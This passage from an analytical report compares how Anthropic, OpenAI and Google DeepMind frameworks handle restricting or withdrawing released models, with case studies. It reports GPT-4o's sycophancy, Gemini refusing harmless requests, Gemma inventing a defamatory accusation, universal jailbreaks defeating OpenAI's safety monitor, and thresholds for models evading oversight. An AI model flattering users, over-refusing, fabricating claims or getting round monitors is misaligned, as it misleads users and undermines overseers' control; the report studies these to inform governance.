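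For Opus 4, Anthropic switched on the kind of classifiers it had planned in October 2024. They covered only biological weapons at first, and Anthropic could exempt vetted organisations from some of the filtering. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, stayed under ASL-2.

The Opus 4 case was not a withdrawal, because nobody lost a model or function they already had. Anthropic had promised interim measures, and then stronger restrictions, only if it needed ASL-3 safeguards that it could not put in place immediately, and it had those safeguards ready on the day it released Opus 4. The case therefore falls outside the classes for rollbacks, restrictions and withdrawals, which cover only actions on a model already in use.

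Applying the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 at release made a later withdrawal less likely. If Anthropic had released the model under ASL-2 and concluded two months later that it needed ASL-3, it would have had to build the filters while customers were using the model. That would have been the first real test of its promise to de-deploy. Anthropic also said that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

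### Whether Anthropic used the promise

Anthropic's log lists no model that the company restricted or withdrew under the promise between October 2024 and February 2026. Judging by its public statements, Anthropic never invoked the promise.

That silence is stronger evidence that Anthropic withdrew no models than that it took no interim measures. Thousands of customers would have noticed if Anthropic had replaced a model with a weaker one, and the company would have had to explain why. Outsiders would probably not have noticed a more sensitive monitoring system. Anthropic had promised to publish summaries of its safety reports when it released a model, and periodic information about possible breaches of the policy, but it had not promised to announce interim measures, so it could have used one without telling the public.

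The threshold that Anthropic came closest to in the log during this period concerned a different danger, automated AI research. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it removed the promise, Anthropic reported its view that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of a junior AI researcher. It conceded that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Even if Anthropic had judged that Opus 4.6 could do this work, the deployment rule would not have required it to withdraw the model, because that threshold called only for the ASL-3 Security Standard and the written case about the model's goals.

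## April 2025: OpenAI's second framework and the rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, six months after Anthropic promised to de-deploy models that it could not make safe. OpenAI knew Anthropic's policy and noted in a footnote that its own new safety reports paralleled Anthropic's, but version 2 has no clause on withdrawing a released model. The words "pause" and "revoke" do not appear in it. "Rollback" appears once, in a passage on undoing changes to OpenAI's computer systems, and "restricted" describes only the permissions that OpenAI gives a model.

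OpenAI included one sentence about safeguards that stop working. Its usefulness depends on what the company measures, who reviews the results and what the reviewers are free to decide.

### High, Critical and the two reports

OpenAI replaced its four risk levels with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the danger from existing routes to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical when it creates a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. The company now tracked three areas and set different requirements for each.

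| Area | A model is High if it can | What OpenAI requires at High |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
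| AI self-improvement | Do as much for every OpenAI researcher as a very capable mid-career engineering assistant | Security controls |

OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical capability level, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework doesn't call for halting anything else, so OpenAI could comply while customers kept using a model it had already released.

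OpenAI also changed how it judges whether a model is safe enough. Under the 2023 beta framework, its staff retested each model with its safeguards on and gave it a second score. OpenAI now called that method flawed and replaced it with two reports. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do with its refusals removed. The Safeguards Report covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well the protections block each of them, and the residual risk that remains. OpenAI will deploy a High model only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk.

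The new method is better suited to protections such as identity checks, which repeating the capability tests would miss. But the old one had an advantage for models in use, because a jailbreak that defeated the filters could have pushed the second score above a published limit. Version 2 has no such score, so OpenAI has to judge whether its protections are still sufficient, and it set no figure for what counts as sufficient.

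OpenAI also tied new assessments mostly to its own actions. The framework applies to any "new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold that no existing Safeguards Report covers. OpenAI's examples include a major change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it, publishing its weights or adding significant features. If OpenAI connected a year-old model to a web browser and a laboratory-ordering system, the old reports would no longer fit and the model would need a new assessment. The rule wouldn't apply if an outside programmer built an equivalent tool around the unchanged model, because OpenAI would have made no new deployment.

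OpenAI treats any single test of a model as a lower bound on what people will get the model to do, and it promised to watch for better techniques and "reassess our evaluations as needed". That is a promise to reconsider the tests, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it will run the improved tests on models it has already released.

### Evidence that arrives after release

Under the framework's rules on sufficiency, OpenAI will check any reasonable evidence that its safeguards "are not working as expected" and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. In its summary of the update, OpenAI called this an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards. The commitment applies most obviously to released models, because most evidence of failure comes from real users.

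OpenAI did not say what happens if the review goes badly. The closest guide is the procedure for a proposed launch, in which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones or "alternative deployment conditions". Those conditions could presumably include restricting the model to vetted customers. As under the beta, the SAG must favour the least disruptive measures that reduce the risk.

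Suppose a jailbreak appears six months after OpenAI releases a model rated High for biology. OpenAI confirms that the jailbreak works and reviews the safeguards, and the SAG concludes that they are too weak. It recommends a stricter filter, which will take three weeks to build. Unlike Anthropic's policy at the time, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to take the model out of use or apply a cruder measure during those three weeks. OpenAI may well do one or the other. If it did neither, critics could call the decision reckless, but it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken a rule.

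The table's wording slightly supports the critic. OpenAI requires biology safeguards *before* external deployment but cybersecurity safeguards *for* external deployment, which could cover the whole time a model is in service. I would not put much weight on this difference, which is probably an accident of drafting. Elsewhere OpenAI writes of "proposed" deployments and "go/no-go" decisions, phrases that fit a launch much better than a service already running.

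OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate legal document, comes closer to a rule for reopening decisions. In it, OpenAI undertakes to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". Staff could use a written list of these conditions to decide when to reassess a released model. The passage doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing the list or to taking a particular step when one of the conditions occurs. The framework also describes an incident response plan, with teams that investigate and contain safety incidents.

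### Who decides

Version 2 keeps much the same chain of authority as the beta. The SAG makes recommendations and the leadership makes decisions, with or without the SAG. OpenAI now stated explicitly that these decisions include accepting any residual risk. The SAG's members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew.

The SAG does have some influence over what counts as High. It recommended treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, as OpenAI recounts in the system card for a later coding model, and the company switched on the corresponding safeguards. (A system card is the safety report that accompanies a release.)

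OpenAI kept the beta framework's fast track for emergencies but dropped the promise of yearly safety drills, saying it preferred to attack and test its safeguards continuously. Only a drill, however, would show whether anyone on duty at night is authorized to switch the model off, since continuous testing looks for flaws in the safeguards themselves. OpenAI requires round-the-clock staff for security incidents at the High capability level, but does not say they have any power over a model's availability.

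The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees OpenAI's leadership, and OpenAI's descriptions of its powers have varied. When the board created the committee in May 2024, its task was to make recommendations to the full board. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, with authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. In February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) attributed the power to delay to the committee itself. Version 2 of the framework, published two months later, gives the committee visibility into the process and the right to review decisions and demand reports, but gives the board the power to reverse a decision or order a different course.

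The most exact statement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission, under the control of its nonprofit parent. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), it agreed that:

- the SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security in developing and deploying models;
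- it can order the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by "halting the release" of a model, even one that OpenAI's thresholds would let through;
- its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the interests of shareholders, in their safety decisions;
- its chair, Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may attend all meetings of the latter;
- the nonprofit must warn the attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

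A California court can hear disputes under this memorandum, so these powers have firmer backing than anything in the framework itself. But they apply most clearly to launches. An approval right applies when the company proposes to do something, and the company can leave a model in service without proposing anything. The power to require mitigation measures doesn't have that limit, and I think it would cover an order to tighten the filters on a released model. Whether it would cover an order to withdraw one depends on what "halting the release" means.

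Readers took the phrase both ways. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), relying on the Delaware attorney general's statement, reported a power to stop the release of a new product. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, spoke of a power to "halt deployments", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Even on Hedley's reading, the committee would have to learn of the problem and meet before it could act. He also doubted the nonprofit's independence, since the two boards were then identical except for Kolter. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two directors, including Kolter, served only on the nonprofit's board.

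### The clause on less careful rivals

Version 2 also contains a clause that might keep a dangerous model in service. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in the same area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

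The press took the clause to be about launches. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model posing a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. Fortune also found safety experts split over the new framework as a whole.

But OpenAI adjusts the requirement for a whole area, so the change would also apply to models already in use. For example, if OpenAI's filters stopped 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and a new jailbreak cut that to 70, a review would probably find the safeguards insufficient. (These numbers are invented; OpenAI publishes none.) If a rival then released an equally capable model whose filters stopped only 40, OpenAI could announce that 70 was now enough, arguing that a determined attacker would simply use the rival's model, and keep its own model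 available.

The conditions limit this move but don't rule it out. The argument works only if the rival's model is as useful to an attacker and as easy to obtain. If OpenAI's model is better at biology, attackers gain something by having it too, and the overall risk goes up. The duty to announce the change also gives outsiders more chance to object than they get when the company quietly decides that a filter is good enough. Still, OpenAI makes the assessment itself, and would do so when it stood to lose the most customers to a rival by withdrawing its model.

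Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any such conditions. When the SAG decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and the protections on them. A careless rival could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look adequate in an ordinary review, and OpenAI would not have to announce it. OpenAI's public disclosures cover major deployments, and it did not promise to publish its later reviews.

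### The GPT-4o rollback

Nine days after publishing version 2, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had already issued five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The new update made it sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter users and agree with them, and led to OpenAI's best-known rollback.

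OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to its training. OpenAI trains a model partly by rating its answers and reinforcing the higher-rated ones. The rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to reward agreement. OpenAI thinks that this signal, together with changes to how the model used memory and newer data, weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

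Before launch, the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version in a comparison liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about flattery itself, and none of the launch checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI put the positive results ahead of the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

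The rest took six days:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI starts sending the update to users, and finishes the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching feedback, OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended. Late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which softens the worst of the behaviour.
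- **Monday 28 April:** It begins a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours because engineers want to avoid causing new faults.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** It publishes its first explanation, late in the evening.

By then, according to VentureBeat (2025), users had reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they put to it and supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes it endorsing harmful statements. OpenAI conceded that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive acts, and that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

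In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training, wider user testing before release and more user control over the model's personality. In a longer account on 2 May, it said it would also treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

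Nearly all of these changes apply before release. OpenAI did not say what evidence would lead it to roll back a version again, how soon it would act, or who would decide. Neither account mentions the SAG or the SSC, or identifies who approved the launch or ordered the rollback.

The rollback is clearly a class (c) case on the test of invocation, because the reason for it lay outside the framework. OpenAI did not cite the framework as a reason, and could hardly have done so. Flattery belonged to none of the three tracked areas. A tracked risk must also be capable of causing severe harm on the framework's scale, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, whereas OpenAI treated this fault as one it could fix. In its second account, OpenAI itself distinguished the frontier risks it tests for extensively before launch from the "more subtle or emerging issues" that real use reveals.

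Version 2 had also just removed persuasion from the tracked areas. OpenAI said persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that it would deal with them through its rules for model behaviour and its misuse investigations. I doubt the timing mattered, because the beta framework had rated a model's skill at writing convincing content, and a model can flatter its user without being any better at that.

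The case is more useful as evidence of how quickly a developer can withdraw a model. OpenAI had a partial fix in place within hours of deciding that something was wrong, and within about two days it had replaced a model version used by hundreds of millions of people. But the earlier version did not have the fault, and few customers would object to getting it back. OpenAI might not have these advantages with a dangerous model. If a jailbreak also worked on the previous model, for example, OpenAI would have no safe version to return to.

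### GPT-5.3-Codex and limits on access

OpenAI first applied its High rating for cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced it on X as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out.

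OpenAI relied on three tests: professional hacking puzzles, a set of real flaws in web software, and simulated attacks on a whole network. Earlier models had failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI regarded passing as necessary but not sufficient for High, because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a well-protected target. The model solved none of a separate, more realistic set of attack scenarios run by the security firm Irregular.

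Because OpenAI treated the model as High, it had to have safeguards ready on release day. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model judges how dangerous they are. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for developers, the company sends high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills, and users whose accounts lose GPT-5.3-Codex in this way can regain it by joining a vetting programme.

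OpenAI described that programme the same day in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could verify their identity, and businesses could apply through their OpenAI representative. Most users needed to do neither, because anyone logged in had the full abilities by default and only those who often used the riskier functions had to verify themselves to keep them. A vetted user who kept asking for help with actual attacks could still lose access.

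These measures restrict the model through rerouting and vetted access, but OpenAI imposed them as conditions of the launch. Customers did not lose a model they had been using freely, apart from individual accounts that the monitor flagged later. The case resembles Anthropic's use of ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and it is not an invocation, even though OpenAI said the framework required the safeguards. GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous coding model, had not met the bar for High, so OpenAI had no reason under its rules to restrict that model.

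For flagged accounts, the effect was still the same as a withdrawal, and some account holders had done nothing wrong. In OpenAI's test of the monitor on deliberately difficult examples, only 24% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more real cases, expected them to affect very little traffic, and planned to judge single requests instead of whole accounts. For later models, it still warns developers that it may temporarily revoke an organisation's access if suspicious activity exceeds its limits.

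The system card is also the best available guide to what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. Hired testers working with earlier models spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the monitor and found six universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on every forbidden request in the test set. The UK's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. It succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI judged that the testers' jailbreaks did not need to delay the launch and said it would fix them. The SAG found the safeguards sufficient.

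OpenAI reasoned that the monitor is only one layer. A user who gets past it may still trigger the account checks, and the company pays people to report jailbreaks and patches them quickly. That is a fair argument, but if OpenAI can release a model with known universal jailbreaks, finding one more after release can hardly show on its own that the safeguards have become insufficient. Showing that would probably take a failure of several layers at once, such as a jailbreak that the account checks also miss, or clear evidence of serious harm.

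The same document shows OpenAI reinterpreting a requirement that had become inconvenient. The framework asks for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use would not meet that standard, because it reviewed the model's actions only after they happened. It then called the requirement ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also carry out long tasks without human direction, an ability for which it admitted having no robust tests. The framework mentions that combination in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards. OpenAI promised to clarify the point in a later version, and by August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

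## May 2024 to April 2026: Google DeepMind's framework and the models Google has pulled

Google DeepMind has never promised to withdraw a released model. It came closest in version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (17 May 2024), where it wrote that it "would put on hold" deployment or development if its safeguards were not ready in time. It weakened that sentence in version 2.0 (4 February 2025) and left it out of versions 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). Anthropic's promise to de-deploy was in force for much of the same period.

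### The hold in version 1.0

In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind set Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), its term for capability thresholds, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It planned to run "early warning evaluations" and aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It also aimed to design them so that a model would trigger them at least that far before reaching a CCL.

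The compute interval between tests was as long as the safety buffer, so in the worst case a warning would arrive when a model had almost reached the threshold. For example, if a model with an effective compute of 1 unit just misses the trigger, its threshold lies a little above 6 units and the next test is due at 6. Anthropic had the same sixfold buffer in 2023 but planned to test at every fourfold increase. The three-month interval mattered more for a model already in use, because a developer can keep fine-tuning a model after release.

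Once a model triggered the warning, Google would write a response plan, normally consisting of security and deployment safeguards, which Google calls mitigations. If the safeguards were not ready, Google "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". Its example of an additional protocol was a more precise test.

That alternative is reasonable for a model still some way from the threshold, since a better test may show that there is no hurry. But it also meant that Google could comply without putting anything on hold. "Further deployment" is ambiguous too. It could mean continuing to serve the model, or only extending it to more customers and products, in which case existing users would keep it. Google's stated aim was that models past a CCL "will not be deployed without appropriate deployment mitigations". A released model that turned out to be past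 a CCL would defeat that aim, and Google gave no steps for correcting the situation.

At one of version 1.0's levels of deployment safeguard, Google would make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards are strong enough, and set a target in advance for keeping the number of incidents below a fixed limit. Exceeding that limit after release would have been clear evidence that the safeguards had failed. However, Google offered the levels only as illustrations and did not assign them to particular thresholds. It also expected to put the framework into practice only by early 2025, so version 1.0 was a plan for most of the time it was current.

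### The Seoul commitments

Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss version 1.0 at an AI safety summit in Seoul the following week. There, on 21 May 2024, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and thirteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement that the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

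The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risks below the thresholds. This is firmer than most of what Google has written in its own framework, but, as with OpenAI's rule on High models, "deploy" may mean only the initial release. The companies also agreed to assess risks across a model's whole life, which supports a broader reading, but they did not mention withdrawal. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a mitigation is adequate, and the agreement provides no penalty for breaking it.

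Google met the deadline with version 2.0, which it published six days before the French summit opened.

### How the hold disappeared

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced the term "alert threshold" for the point at which a test flags a model. It also replaced the fixed testing intervals with an intention to evaluate Google's most powerful models "regularly". If a flagged model posed risks that readily available mitigations might not cover, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" while Google prepared better mitigations.

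The new sentence covers released models slightly better than the old one because it no longer refers to "further" deployment. A hold on deployment could naturally include switching off a service. But Google had gone from describing what it would do to describing what a plan might contain. It also said that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

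Version 2.0 was firmer about launches, allowing a model past a CCL into general availability only after an internal body had judged its safety case adequate. Google defined general availability as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses, so the rule didn't cover a limited preview. After release, Google would update the safety case by having its own testers attack the model further and by reconsidering the threats, and it "may" update the safeguards. Google also said it should periodically review its mitigations in light of misuse incidents, continued testing and monitoring statistics.

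In version 3.0, Google DeepMind extended the launch rule to all external deployments and to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) described these as reviews "prior to external launches" when it announced the change. The response plan no longer included the hold and now consisted mainly of mitigations, with extra capability tests for models still far from a threshold.

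Google also limited its promise to do a new risk assessment when a later version of a model gained meaningful abilities. The promise applied only "until the model is retired or we deploy a more capable model". Companies often keep older models in service for many months after releasing a better one, so Google could have stopped reassessing a model that customers were still using, even if Google was still updating it.

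Google DeepMind removed that limit from version 3.1. The framework now requires a new assessment when a new version of a model has materially greater abilities that could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable, and it says the company may also check models that are no longer at the frontier. As with OpenAI's rules, the trigger is a change the company itself makes. If outsiders found a way to draw much greater abilities out of an unchanged Gemini model, Google would have to learn of it through post-market monitoring, its term for the information it collects about a model in use.

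The table sets out the wording that bears most directly on released models.

| Version | Safeguards not ready when the warning comes | Review after release | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols | Periodic attack tests, as an illustration | Nobody named |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | The response plan "may involve" a hold | The safety case "will be updated"; safeguards "may be" | Internal councils, with three given as examples |
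| 3.0 (September 2025) | No mention of a hold | Safety case and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary" | "The appropriate governance function" |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | No mention of a hold | Both "may be updated" after monitoring | "The appropriate governance function" |

### What version 3.1 commits Google to

Google's firmest language in version 3.1 is about launching a model. External deployments of a model past a threshold "take place only after" the appropriate governance function has found the remaining risk acceptable. It would be clear whether Google had met this condition, which is close to the Seoul pledge, at least for a model that has not yet been released.

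The framework's wording is weaker for models already in use. Google "may" update its safety cases and mitigations after monitoring, and it will "strive to learn" from what the monitoring finds. If it makes a material change to a safety case, it will submit the change for internal review, but the only result it mentions is that the review "might result in updates to the related residual risk assessment or safety case". Google says the process should let it "detect substantial changes that invalidate our risk assessment", but it doesn't say what it will do to the model when it detects one.

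One can infer a stricter duty from the framework. Google considers a model past a misuse threshold acceptable "for further development or deployment" only if mitigations have brought the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. If an updated assessment showed that the mitigations no longer kept the risk at that level, Google would have to restrict or withdraw the model to follow its own rule. But in judging the remaining risk, Google may consider whether other companies offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, which could let it keep the model available. It doesn't have to disclose that it considered this.

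The response plan doesn't help much with a released model either. In the glossary, Google describes response plans as a way "to prepare for future models reaching a CCL". A plan can include any mitigation listed in the framework, such as monitoring, action against individual accounts, repairing jailbreaks and verifying users. Several of these would restrict a released model, but withdrawal isn't on the list. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the plan may also consist of moving that threshold, if Google judges that the model is still distant from the CCL and its risks are acceptable. That can be sensible when a test has become too easy to reveal anything.

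The most serious situation in the document, described under the heading of disclosure, is a model that has reached a CCL and "poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". In that case, Google aims to share relevant information with government authorities. It has kept almost the same sentence since version 2.0. Google does not say, in that sentence or the text around it, that it would stop offering the model.

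Version 3.1 does contain one firm duty that continues after release. Google added a lower tier of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is significant but not severe. One TCL covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" for such a model, though it sets no interval for them. If the risk from using the model inside the company is unacceptable without additional safeguards, Google will apply them.

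### Who approves, and who is outside the room

Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance. Google describes its internal structure as well established and comprehensive. It says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and that there are legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems. The section names no body, committee or official. Elsewhere, the document assigns approvals to "the appropriate governance function".

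Version 2.0 had been more specific about oversight. In it, Google said that response plans, including any plan to hold a model, would go for approval to bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council or the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the framework was working. Google did not name the councils' members or say which council would handle which case. It removed the councils' names in version 3.0 and did not restore them when it added the governance section.

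A member of the research organisation GovAI, writing in a personal capacity, called the section "thin" in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The author objects that Google doesn't say who makes each decision, who could stop a deployment, how staff escalate a problem, or how the company settles disagreements between its teams. The post is otherwise fairly favourable. Its author thinks the lower thresholds will help Google manage risks before they become severe, and welcomes the stronger security standard for models past the misuse thresholds.

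The criticism applies more strongly to a model in use, because the model stays available by default while teams disagree or if nobody knows who may switch it off. A disagreement before launch delays the release, which is usually the safe outcome.

A company of Google's size probably has working procedures for taking faulty products offline, whether or not it publishes them, and naming a council probably protects nobody by itself. Outsiders cannot check whether a decision followed unpublished procedures, however, and the people with authority over ordinary product faults may not understand a biological or cybersecurity threshold.

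Google alone makes the decision. Version 3.1 provides for involving external experts "as needed" and engaging governments "where appropriate", but Google decides when those conditions are met. The GovAI author wanted to know when outsiders would take part, in what role and with what information.

The Seoul signatories had promised to explain how, if at all, governments, academics and the public were involved in assessing the risks of their models. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google might be breaking that promise, because it would not answer directly when asked whether it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to American or British government evaluators. Google had also released the model without the safety report that was supposed to accompany it. The company has since disclosed more, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing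 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Outside testers can supply evidence, but the framework gives them no power to block or end a release.

### What happened when Gemini models set off the alarm

According to Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in an extract reproduced by ConductAtlas, the model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it, but fell short of the CCL. Google added that it continued to deploy mitigations in that area. It released both models. This is consistent with the framework, which treats an alert as a reason to examine a model more closely and strengthen its safeguards.

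Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026. It withheld the model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google wrote in its October safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the TCL for stealth. Argon was a restricted launch and falls outside the test of invocation, because no customer lost anything they had been using.

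The episode also helps to date the framework. Version 3.1 was the latest on Google DeepMind's list as of July 2026, and the company was still using the new category of threshold it introduced to assess Argon in October.

Mowshowitz noticed that Google, like its competitors, increasingly reaches its conclusions by running many tests and then judging the results as a whole. He thought this works if a company has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its rules, and fails completely if it doesn't. He had found the three leading developers' decisions reasonable so far, but thought none of them was willing to commit to anything.

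### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

Google's best-known shutdown of part of a released system came three months before the company had a framework. In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot, which it soon renamed Gemini. Users found that it often drew historical figures inaccurately. When asked for German soldiers of the 1940s, for example, it produced people of several races in Nazi-era uniforms. Google acknowledged the problem on 21 February and paused the generation of images of people the next day.

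Google restricted Gemini by removing one function, making pictures of people. Gemini could still answer questions and make other pictures. On 23 February, Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was obviously wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google restored the function in late August, after about six months, with a newer image model and at first only for paying subscribers.

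Google said the reason for the pause was that the pictures were inaccurate and sometimes offensive. This puts the pause in class (c), for acts whose reason lay outside any framework. Google had no framework provision to invoke at the time, and the fault would have fallen far short of a CCL in every version published since.

### Gemma in AI Studio, November 2025

Gemma is a family of smaller Google models whose weights anyone can download. Google also offered it in AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. At the end of October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Gemma had defamed her by inventing an accusation of sexual misconduct and citing links that did not support it. At the start of November, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio.

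Google said that it had never meant Gemma for consumers, but that people who were not developers had been using the site to ask it factual questions. It said it removed the model from the site to prevent confusion. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and Google had no control over copies that people had already downloaded. The model therefore remained widely available and could still invent the same kind of accusation.

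Version 3.0 was in force by then, but it did not apply to this case. The nearest threshold, for harmful manipulation, concerns a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm on a severe scale. A false statement about one person, however damaging to her, is a different kind of fault. The removal of Gemma therefore also belongs in class (c).

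## February 2026: Anthropic replaces the promise with published risk assessments

Anthropic removed its promise to de-deploy unsafe models on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the RSP took effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has no clause on taking a released model out of use. Anthropic now promises to publish regular assessments of the risks from its models and to explain in each one whether the benefits justify those risks.

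The change was part of a complete rewrite. Version 3.0 replaces the required safeguards for each threshold with two lists, one of measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and one of measures it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to alone. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic still promises on its own to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. For the higher thresholds, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the research institute RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves, but it does not promise to reach that level itself.

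| Version | In force from (2026) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Drops the promise to de-deploy; adds Risk Reports, a list of public safety goals, and commitments that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Adds that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too; redefines the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the LTBT request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
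| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research; lets a Risk Report describe the situation up to 30 days before publication |

### What a Risk Report has to contain

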